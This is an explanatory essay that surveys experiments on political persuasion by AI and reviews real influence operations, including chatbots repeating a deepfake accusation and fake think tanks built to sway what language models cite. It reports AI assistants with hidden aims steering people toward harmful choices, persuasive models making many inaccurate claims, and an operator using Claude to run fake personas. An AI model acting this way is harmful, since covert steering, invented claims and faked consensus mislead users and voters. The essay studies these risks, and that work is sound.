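*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that combining the most effective model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among those initially opposed.

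Conversations about elections produced smaller shifts, at least in the United States. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, which Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate it argued for rose by two to three points. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters a little over two towards Trump. In Canada and Poland the shifts averaged about ten points. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point.

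In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared AI with campaign videos in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, some participants talked with one of four models that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Others watched a person make the case in a 30- to 60-second video, and a third group watched something unrelated to politics. The models raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. But the typical chat ran to seven turns, with 614 words from the model, and took far longer than the video, so the models were not necessarily more persuasive per minute.

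It is less clear how much the conversation itself adds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found shifts of 2.5 to 4 points and no clear gain from conversation over a single generic message. The two results may be compatible, because conversation may help only if the AI uses it to argue. One of the methods that Argyle and colleagues tested was motivational interviewing, in which the persuader mostly asks questions and lets people persuade themselves. In Hackenburg and colleagues' larger study, models that used a similar listening technique did worse than models that simply tried to be persuasive.

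Researchers also disagree about whether personal data makes AI more persuasive. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 people debate either each other or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, the odds that they agreed more with it after the debate were 82% higher than in debates between two people. That increase would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 26% to 161%. Without the information, the increase was 21%, which could have been due to chance. In a much larger sample, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested three ways of tailoring the argument and found an average gain of 0.43 points, and never more than one point.

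The larger study deserves more weight, and it counts against Robert Green's idea that personal profiles are what make cognitive warfare distinctive. However, its models were given only people's initial views, their reasons for them and facts such as age and party, so someone with stolen medical and financial records might be more persuasive.

How a company trains a model after the first, general stage matters more than personal data. A tenfold increase in the computing power used in the first stage was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and sent that reply to the participant. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level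 with one version of GPT-4o, and a group with modest resources could use the same method.

### AI against practised human persuaders

An effect of nine points would be less remarkable if a persuasive person could match it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

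The human persuaders included ordinary online workers and the best of 1,154 such workers, selected through a four-round tournament. Another group consisted of 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, which the other human persuaders then also had to use. Later the researchers recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best performers in each skilled group could win up to £1,000.

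| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 16 hours of research, 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

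For the coaching, the debaters used a tool that let them talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They wrote longer messages afterwards and made more factual claims. Their average gain was one point, which could have been chance. No individual human had an estimated effect as high as the AI's average. Among people who started out opposed, 48% ended up in support after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the groups of humans.

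Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7. Without the restriction, the AI wrote almost 300 words per message and answered in under a second, whereas a debater wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. Because the researchers changed speed and length together, they can't tell which matters more. The result does suggest that the AI's lead came from writing more in less time rather than from a deeper understanding of its listeners.

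The experiment's design favoured fast writers. To keep AI-written text out of the human messages, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A real campaign worker would have prepared paragraphs ready to paste. Debaters and canvassers also do most of their work aloud, where they might be more persuasive and where the AI's speed would help it less, because nobody can listen to 300 words in a second. The AI's lead is therefore limited to typed conversation, but modern campaigning relies heavily on text messages and apps such as WhatsApp.

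### Factual claims, true and false

That extra volume most likely consists of more facts, or what look like facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly assigned their models one of eight strategies. Models told to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to recast the argument in moral terms did worse than those given the plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points.

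In the contest with the experts, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in their effects. After adjusting for that number, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues could no longer detect a difference between human and AI persuaders. People who talked with the slowed AI rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and what they had learned about 12 points lower, but their sense of being understood was only about 7 points lower.

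Many of these claims were false. In the 2025 study, an automated checker that agreed closely with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of claims as more accurate than not. But when the researchers told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. Lin and colleagues told their models to stick to the facts, but the models still made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates.

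The falsehoods don't seem to be why people are persuaded. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues instructed one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The 2026 experiments suggest the same, since the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

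Chen and colleagues gave their models the same instructions to use facts but found no overall advantage. In their second experiment, the instructions raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more named sources and figures had no larger shifts, while those in which the model urged people to do something, such as phone a representative, had much larger ones. The shift may have prompted the urging, because a model could suggest a phone call after someone starts to agree. The drop for GPT-5 is harder to dismiss, since the researchers assigned the instructions at random. Supplying facts is probably a strong method for many models but not the best one for all of them.

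Nobody has yet established why making more claims should be more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three possibilities: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Someone who changes her mind for either of the first two reasons could be reasoning well, provided the claims are true. Judging a case by the number of claims is a shortcut, like taking ease of reading as a sign of truth, and an AI can easily exploit it.

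### What remains after months

Most of the effect fades. A month after the conversations, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues could still detect 36% to 42% of it, and about a third remained in the American election experiment. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had 2,782 of their participants rate the issues again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

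These figures suggest that most of the effect fades in the first weeks and the rest fades much more slowly. If the effect kept shrinking at the rate of the first month, almost nothing would remain after ten months. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and questions.

The remaining 1.9 points suggest that participants were not merely telling researchers what they wanted to hear, a common doubt about such experiments, since few people would keep doing so for ten months. Otherwise, the decay supports Budak and colleagues' account of how quickly such effects fade. It would matter little to a campaigner who could arrange the conversations for the week before a vote. Repeated conversations might also renew the effect, but the follow-up did not test that.

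### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

People's actions matter more to a campaign than their answers on a rating scale. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. The researchers instructed the models to win a signature without revealing that aim. They counted only participants who completed the signing process, which required opening a separate page, entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive updates. Talking with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat.

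The conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These correlations compare conditions rather than individuals, so a person's opinion may still affect whether she signs. They are also imprecise. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second.

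The randomly assigned instructions to use facts about the issue provide better evidence. In the second experiment, this strategy was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would sign produced a gain of 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the methods produced a gain of 23.7 points.

The explanation may be that the conversations persuade some people and mobilise others. Attitudes moved mainly among people who did not support the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. For example, one woman might rate a petition on animal welfare at 35 and another might rate it at 90. After a conversation full of facts, the first moves to 55 but doesn't care enough to sign. The second stays at 90 and signs because someone has asked her to. Measuring attitudes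 would detect an effect only on the first woman, and counting signatures would detect one only on the second.

The flood example has the same structure. An argument that raises the resident's estimate from 5% to 25% changes her belief a great deal, but she stays, because she would leave only at 30%. If her estimate were already 29%, an increase of one percentage point would make her leave.

The results for donations were similar to those for signatures. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect from either.

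In all these experiments the AI had instructions to persuade. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested an AI that only had to give advice. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI as much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, and it wrote eight times as many words. Yet those who had talked with it pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and the differences could have been due to chance.

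With roughly 140 people in each group, the study could have missed a difference of a few pounds. But a likely reason for the result is that the model, however convincing, wasn't steering people towards any particular amount. When the researchers put the donation question to it directly, it gave away the full £97 all 20 times. In conversation it adapted to the person it was talking to and suggested about £37 on average, almost exactly what the human advisers suggested.

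### Assistants with a hidden aim

An adviser that steers people toward a particular choice is more worrying, because people may treat its arguments as help. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or handling a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might be a suspiciously cheap model that nobody could check, or one with subscription fees that would eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated the options, talked with a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again.

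One version of the assistant tried to help. Another had a hidden instruction to steer people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instruction plus a list of psychological tactics.

| Change after the conversation | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
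| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Sabour and colleagues give slightly different financial figures in their summary (35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim), but the gap is large in both sets. The list of tactics had almost no additional effect, which agrees with what Akbulut and colleagues later found at Google DeepMind. Few participants noticed the deception. In the financial problems, 87% found the assistant with a hidden aim helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

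These effects look far larger than those in the political studies, but the task made people easier to influence. The products had no names or brands, the money was imaginary, and participants were choosing for an invented customer. They had nobody else to ask, whereas someone spending her own money can read reviews or ask a friend. Even with the helpful assistant, more than a quarter of financial choices ended up worse than before, which suggests that many people had no firm preference.

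In the closest later experiment, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Smith, Eslami and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective. They found that warnings during the chat cut movement towards that objective by 78%. Because everyone in the study talked with the manipulative AI, it cannot confirm the main result of Sabour and colleagues, that people choose worse with such an assistant than with an honest one.

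### From the experiment to ordinary life

These experiments make it hard to maintain the strong version of Mercier's argument, that people hardly change their minds when a stranger argues with them. The weaker version, that large-scale persuasion is rare because few people will listen, is easier to defend, since the participants were paid for their time. Those in the 2025 study could have stopped after two exchanges without losing pay, and on average they went on for seven, so many evidently found the conversation interesting. But they had already set the time aside, with no television, children or rival campaign competing for their attention.

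The effect on public opinion depends on how many people have such conversations. Calculated roughly, if one voter in 20 had a conversation as persuasive as those in the 2026 experiments, the average opinion of all voters would move by about 0.6 points straight afterwards, of which 0.1 points would remain ten months later. A close election can be decided by less than 0.6 points, but the other side can use AI too, and the two efforts would partly cancel out.

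The companies that make AI assistants have much less difficulty reaching people. Hundreds of millions of people already talk with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and they start those conversations themselves. A developer that gave its assistant a hidden aim, or an intruder who did so, would already have an audience. The experiments give most reason for concern about this case, although Sabour and colleagues tested such an assistant only on imaginary choices.

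Other differences from ordinary life could make the real effects larger or smaller. Participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas a covert campaigner would not disclose that aim. The human persuaders were all strangers to their listeners, and a friend or family doctor might do much better than a debating champion. The AI was also unfamiliar to participants, and no one knows how far people would follow an assistant they had relied on for years.

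The actions were also small. Signing a petition takes a minute, and giving away part of an unexpected £1 costs little. People may take more care over larger steps, such as refusing a vaccine or changing their vote, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues do not claim that their results extend to these.

None of the political experiments shows that people were worse off for changing their minds. If a chatbot had explained the official's record to the resident by the river and raised her estimate of the chance of a flood from 20% to 67%, such an experiment would have recorded 47 points of persuasion, and her judgement would have improved. Most of the claims in the 2025 study were accurate, and some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the relevant comparison is with what people would otherwise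 have read or heard, and much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading too.

Accuracy alone can't show whether people were misled, because 37 true claims on one side of a question can mislead as badly as a false one. Sabour and colleagues designed one option in each problem to be the best, so they could show that people chose worse. Questions about the minimum wage or asylum rules have no such option.

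## What AI-assisted influence operations have achieved in practice

Researchers can pay people to talk with an AI, but influence operations have to find their own audience. Operators need content, accounts to post it from, reach (people who see it), and enough credibility for those people to believe it or pass it on. Language models have made content far cheaper, since one operator can now produce fluent posts in a dozen languages. They also make accounts cheaper to run, because a model can give each one a life story and a consistent voice. They do much less to win followers, and they can't give a new website a good reputation. If a lack of reach and credibility is what limits these operations, AI could move opinions by ten points in a conversation and still change little in an election.

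### How analysts grade an operation

Analysts can measure an influence operation by what its operators did, how many people saw it, whether it spread beyond its first audience, or whether it changed anyone's decisions. The operators' activity is the easiest to measure. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, recorded 505 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2024, involving about 38,000 websites and social media accounts. These figures measure effort, so a campaign of ten thousand unread posts would score highly.

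Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations who later joined OpenAI, devised the Breakout Scale in 2020 to grade how far an operation spreads.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on each of several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into the mainstream press or broadcasting |
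| 5 | A celebrity, politician or other prominent person amplifies it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

The scale helps investigators decide which operations need attention, but it doesn't measure harm to anyone's judgement. If the forged message from the gauging station reached only the resident by the river, and she stayed and drowned, it would rank in Category 1. It would rank in Category 5 if a famous television presenter repeated it, even if every household ignored it and left. Even Category 6 records a reaction without identifying its cause. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a covert campaign on TikTok. The annulment was a concrete response, but nobody has established how many votes the campaign changed.

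DISARM is a public catalogue of techniques used in influence operations, modelled on the lists that computer-security teams keep of hackers' methods. It gives each technique, such as inventing an expert or impersonating a newspaper, a standard label so that analysts in different countries can recognise the same methods. The catalogue describes what operators tried but doesn't measure what they achieved. Counting the manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies doesn't measure their effect either, and in Google DeepMind's experiments that count poorly predicted whether people changed their minds.

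### Two campaigns that used ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose operators the company had banned. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America through an invented persona called Mia Clark, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the centre's published work seemed to be these researchers' own rather than AI-generated text.

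The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, though they also used it to forge leaked documents and script audio recordings, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In one report, they claimed to have emailed schools in Lima in May 2026, posing as the local education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles detest. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

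OpenAI rated this operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered it the most complex operation it had found. OpenAI also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. People who report to a superior have a reason to exaggerate, so their own documents are poor evidence of success.

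The Iranian campaign allows a more useful comparison because the same operators used the same AI in two ways. They used it to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict, which they pitched to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators also used the AI to generate batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2.

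ChatGPT could easily write either kind of text, but the articles spread further because real editors accepted them, which gave them an established outlet's readers and reputation. OpenAI saw the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it had exposed in two and a half years, with content published in real media tending to spread further than content from fake accounts. It also observed that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before modern AI, and that AI had only made some of the work easier. Google's threat analysts had reached a similar view in January 2025, when they found that state-backed groups were using Gemini to research, draft and translate propaganda faster but had gained no new capabilities from it.

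None of this shows how many people read the Iranian articles, let alone believed them. An outlet's two million followers are an upper limit on an article's audience, and most followers of a page never see most of its posts.

### The Talarico video

James Talarico, a Democrat and former schoolteacher, ran for the US Senate in Texas in 2026. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, an account on X posted two videos in which a man said that Talarico had sexually assaulted him when he was a pupil. The accusation was false. The former pupil whose name the account had used told Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) that he was not the man shown, that Talarico had never abused him, and that he had been "a great teacher". He thought somebody had taken pictures from his Facebook page.

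A detection tool rated both videos more than 99% likely to be AI-generated. Such tools make mistakes, but the man's lips also did not match the sound, and his body stayed oddly still. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, independently judged that AI had probably generated the video, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). Darren Linvill of Clemson University and the analysis company Graphika attributed it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for staged accusations. Linvill's evidence included accounts that had shared the group's earlier material. The Russian embassy did not respond to the Associated Press, and has denied interfering in past American elections.

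NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reconstructs how the video spread. The original account was a month old and had few followers. Fifteen accounts that Linvill identified as bots immediately shared its post. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and other accounts then shared those posts in replies to politicians and journalists. One of the three had advertised for paid partnerships. By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two had removed their posts. Copies were still online a week after the first post, some with hundreds of shares.

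The Talarico video collected about 857,000 views in its first 24 hours, according to the security company Alethea. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports this as more than 850,000 people, but the figure can't support that claim, because one person can view a video several times and bots can view it too. Days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fake election posts, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). That report predates the Talarico video, so it doesn't show that anyone inflated this count, but it is a good reason to treat the number with caution.

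Even at face value, 857,000 views is a modest number for a contest of this size. The close Texas Senate race of 2018 was decided by about 215,000 votes. Even on the impossible assumption that every view came from a different Texan voter who backed the winner, one in eight of those voters would have had to switch sides, or one in four stay at home, to overturn that margin. Lisa Kaplan, Alethea's founder, thinks turnout is the more likely target so late in a campaign, because anger and fear affect whether people vote. Linvill doubts that the videos convert many people. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," he told NPR, but an operation can reinforce what people already believe.

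AI's contribution is also uncertain. In 2024 the same group used a former student's stolen identity to make a very similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president. Later analysis found that somebody had impersonated the former student without AI, though many people had taken the video for a deepfake, and it reportedly reached millions (AI Incident Database). The 2026 version may have been cheaper or more convincing, but on these figures it did not reach more people.

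### How chatbots came to repeat it

The new element in the Talarico case was that AI systems later repeated the false claim. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked several AI systems whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim, as did AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results, which cited pages that did not mention the matter.

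Somebody had accused him, so answering the question with only "yes" would have been literally true but badly misleading. A good answer also had to say that the accuser was probably fabricated, and chatbots had almost no sources at the time from which to learn this. Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News on 21 October and found no report of the accusation from an established outlet.

Researchers call such a gap a data void, meaning a subject that people are searching for but on which little reliable material exists. Whoever publishes first can fill it. Breaking news creates data voids because rumours can be published before journalists have checked the facts. Search engines have the same problem, but they show a list of pages, so a user can notice that all of them are obscure. A chatbot condenses those pages into a confident paragraph, and the user loses that clue unless the chatbot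 mentions how thin its sources are.

In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that chatbots gave the claim the authority of an answer and helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. Her point about authority is plausible, but no figures support the one about audience. NewsGuard entered the question itself, so its test shows what the chatbots would have told a voter who asked, but not how many voters asked.

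Chatbots handle false claims better once someone has published a rebuttal. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All corrected the premise, and Gemini traced the claim to a Russian disinformation campaign. Researchers at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, likewise found between February and August 2026 that chatbots consistently rejected familiar conspiracy theories about rigged machines and mass voter fraud. But *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. A newly posted video has no fact-checks for a chatbot to draw on.

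### Material written for machines to read

Brandt thinks it is unclear whether Storm-1516 targeted chatbots or merely benefited from them. Other operators do seem to target them.

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy looked like an American think tank. According to Orr Bueno (2026), in *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, a marketing firm working for the Israeli government created it and published more than 100 reports in little over a week, none with a named author. The firm sells a service it describes as "engineered for how large language models evaluate credibility". Orr Bueno infers that the firm had worked out which signals make a source look trustworthy to an AI system and built an institution to supply them. Accurate reports could still help the campaign by making one side of an argument easier for a chatbot to find and cite, and a fact-checker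 would have no reason to flag them. Orr Bueno does not report measuring whether any chatbot's answers changed.

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that pose as news outlets, relies on volume. In 2025 it had at least 150 domains in 46 languages and published more than 10,000 articles a day (Daily Declaration, 2025). By 2026 it had grown to nearly 300 sites, according to Decode39. Eleven of them repeated a false claim that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying in a river while trying to escape the draft. A program that treats each site as an independent source would count eleven confirmations of a claim that came from one.

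Audits show that chatbots can repeat material of this kind. In June 2024 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots 57 questions about false stories invented by John Mark Dougan, an American who runs fake local news sites from Moscow. The chatbots repeated the stories 32% of the time, often citing his sites as reliable (Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024)). But auditors choose falsehoods that they already know a network has spread, and many are so obscure that hardly anyone else has written about them. It is therefore hard to tell whether a chatbot repeats a claim because thousands of copies outweighed better sources or because there were no better sources. If there were none, one page would have had the same effect as ten thousand, and the remedy is to publish a good account quickly rather than to block the network. A 32% failure rate on such questions is also weak evidence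 of how chatbots answer the questions that ordinary users ask.

Chatbots can also mislead voters when no adversary is involved. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Microsoft acknowledged in September 2026 that election information can be difficult for AI, partly because the information changes quickly. For example, a chatbot might give a polling station's old address.

A voter who goes to the wrong polling station on a chatbot's advice loses her vote, just as she would if a foreign agent had sent her there. This is only a product fault if cognitive security is defined by an adversary's intent, but a definition based on effect groups it with the Talarico case. By that definition it may well matter more, because many people ask where to vote and act on the answer immediately.

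### Swarms of invented people

The campaigns investigators have caught so far mostly needed people to run them. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues argue that this is about to change. They describe groups of AI agents that coordinate towards one goal, with each persona keeping its own identity and memory, joining a real online community and adapting to how its members respond. These agents would be harder to spot than copy-and-paste bots, which repeat each other, because they would disagree about details, make jokes and talk about the weather.

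Their main worry is a faked consensus. People reasonably give weight to what many others believe, provided those others made up their minds separately. Suppose the resident, after hearing the warning, puts the odds of a flood at 2:1. Five neighbours then post that they have looked at the river and are staying, and she halves her odds after each post. The odds fall to 1:16, a chance of about 6%, and she stays. If one operator wrote all five posts, they should count as one at most. Her odds would then be 1:1, and at 50% she would still leave. No single post has to be persuasive, because she is misled by believing that the posts are independent. Experiments in which one AI argues with one person don't measure this effect.

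The argument is a forecast based on what the technology can do, and the record so far only partly supports it. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote the comments and decided when each persona should like, share or reply. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic thought the operator wanted long-lasting relationships rather than attention, but nobody measured whether those relationships changed any opinions. The batches of comments from the Iranian campaign drew almost no response. In the Talarico case, the fifteen bots shared the post at once, but the operators relied on three accounts with real followings as well.

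AI agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the failure of clumsy bots is weak evidence that more capable ones would fail. A successful swarm would also be the hardest kind of operation to find.

### The record of elections since 2024

Studies of the 2024 elections, held in countries with about half the world's population, found little evidence of the disruption that many commentators had expected from deepfakes. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 political uses of AI from that year and found no intent to deceive in half of them, such as the translation of candidates' speeches. They argued that most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI. The Alan Turing Institute in London found only 27 viral items of AI-generated content in the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no evidence that AI had changed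 a result. These findings fit the argument of Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier that a larger supply of falsehoods changes little if demand stays the same.

AI fakes had become more common by 2026, but they were still only part of the problem. After Spain's general election on 29 November, fact-checkers reported AI-generated videos and fake polls aimed at candidates on all sides, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026). Unfounded claims of electoral fraud, a long-standing theme, were the largest category, making up a quarter of the disinformation they debunked. Some fakes also come openly from domestic political organisations. In March 2026, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an AI-generated advertisement in which Talarico appears to speak lines he never filmed (Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026)).

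The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that AI-generated content can change beliefs in experiments as effectively as human writing. It also concludes that real-world use of such content for manipulation is documented but not widespread, though it may grow as the systems improve. The report came out in February, before the American midterms.

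All these assessments rest on detected operations, which are unlikely to be typical. OpenAI can investigate only people who use its models. A group that runs a freely available model on its own computers leaves no records with any company, and careful operators are harder to catch than careless ones. These gaps could make operations look less effective than they are. But companies and journalists publicise the most striking cases and ignore hundreds of failures, which has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

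Some operations may also succeed in ways that view counts don't measure. Matryoshka, a Russian campaign that fakes clips from well-known broadcasters, targeted elections in Sweden, Germany and France in 2026. Orr Bueno reports that researchers think it aims less to reach the public than to discredit the media and waste fact-checkers' time. A fake can serve that purpose even if only fact-checkers watch it, much as the propaganda in the Norland scenario influenced officials who didn't believe it.

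Google and Microsoft probably have some of the missing evidence on chatbots. They could check how many people asked their chatbots about Talarico in the day after the video appeared, what the chatbots replied, and whether those people then read a correction. NewsGuard asked both companies for comment, and neither responded.

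## Whether the damage is false belief or general distrust

A fake clip bearing a broadcaster's logo can harm even someone who never believes it. After seeing several, she may hesitate to believe the broadcaster's next genuine report. Most research on misinformation measures how many falsehoods people accept, but some scholars think it matters more that people reject true information.

In 2019 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron wrote about deepfakes, recordings that AI has generated or altered to show things that never happened. They argued that as people learn how easy deepfakes are to make, a guilty person can more easily dismiss a genuine recording, an advantage they called the liar's dividend. In 2020 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues extended this worry about distrust to whole societies. They used the term "epistemic security" for protecting a society's ability to produce,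 share and assess reliable information. A false belief can be corrected as long as people still trust a source of corrections, but if they trust none, every later falsehood is harder to correct. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) mentions an extreme case from Gabon, where the allegation that a video of the president in good health was a deepfake helped to set off a failed coup.

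Defenders of the older view, that false belief is the harm, have a good reply. The resident who stopped trusting the official stayed at home because she put the chance of a flood at 20%, which was far too low. Distrust hurt her only by making her estimate wrong. Distrust can also be deserved. If the official really had warned of a flood whenever it rained, she would have been right to ignore him.

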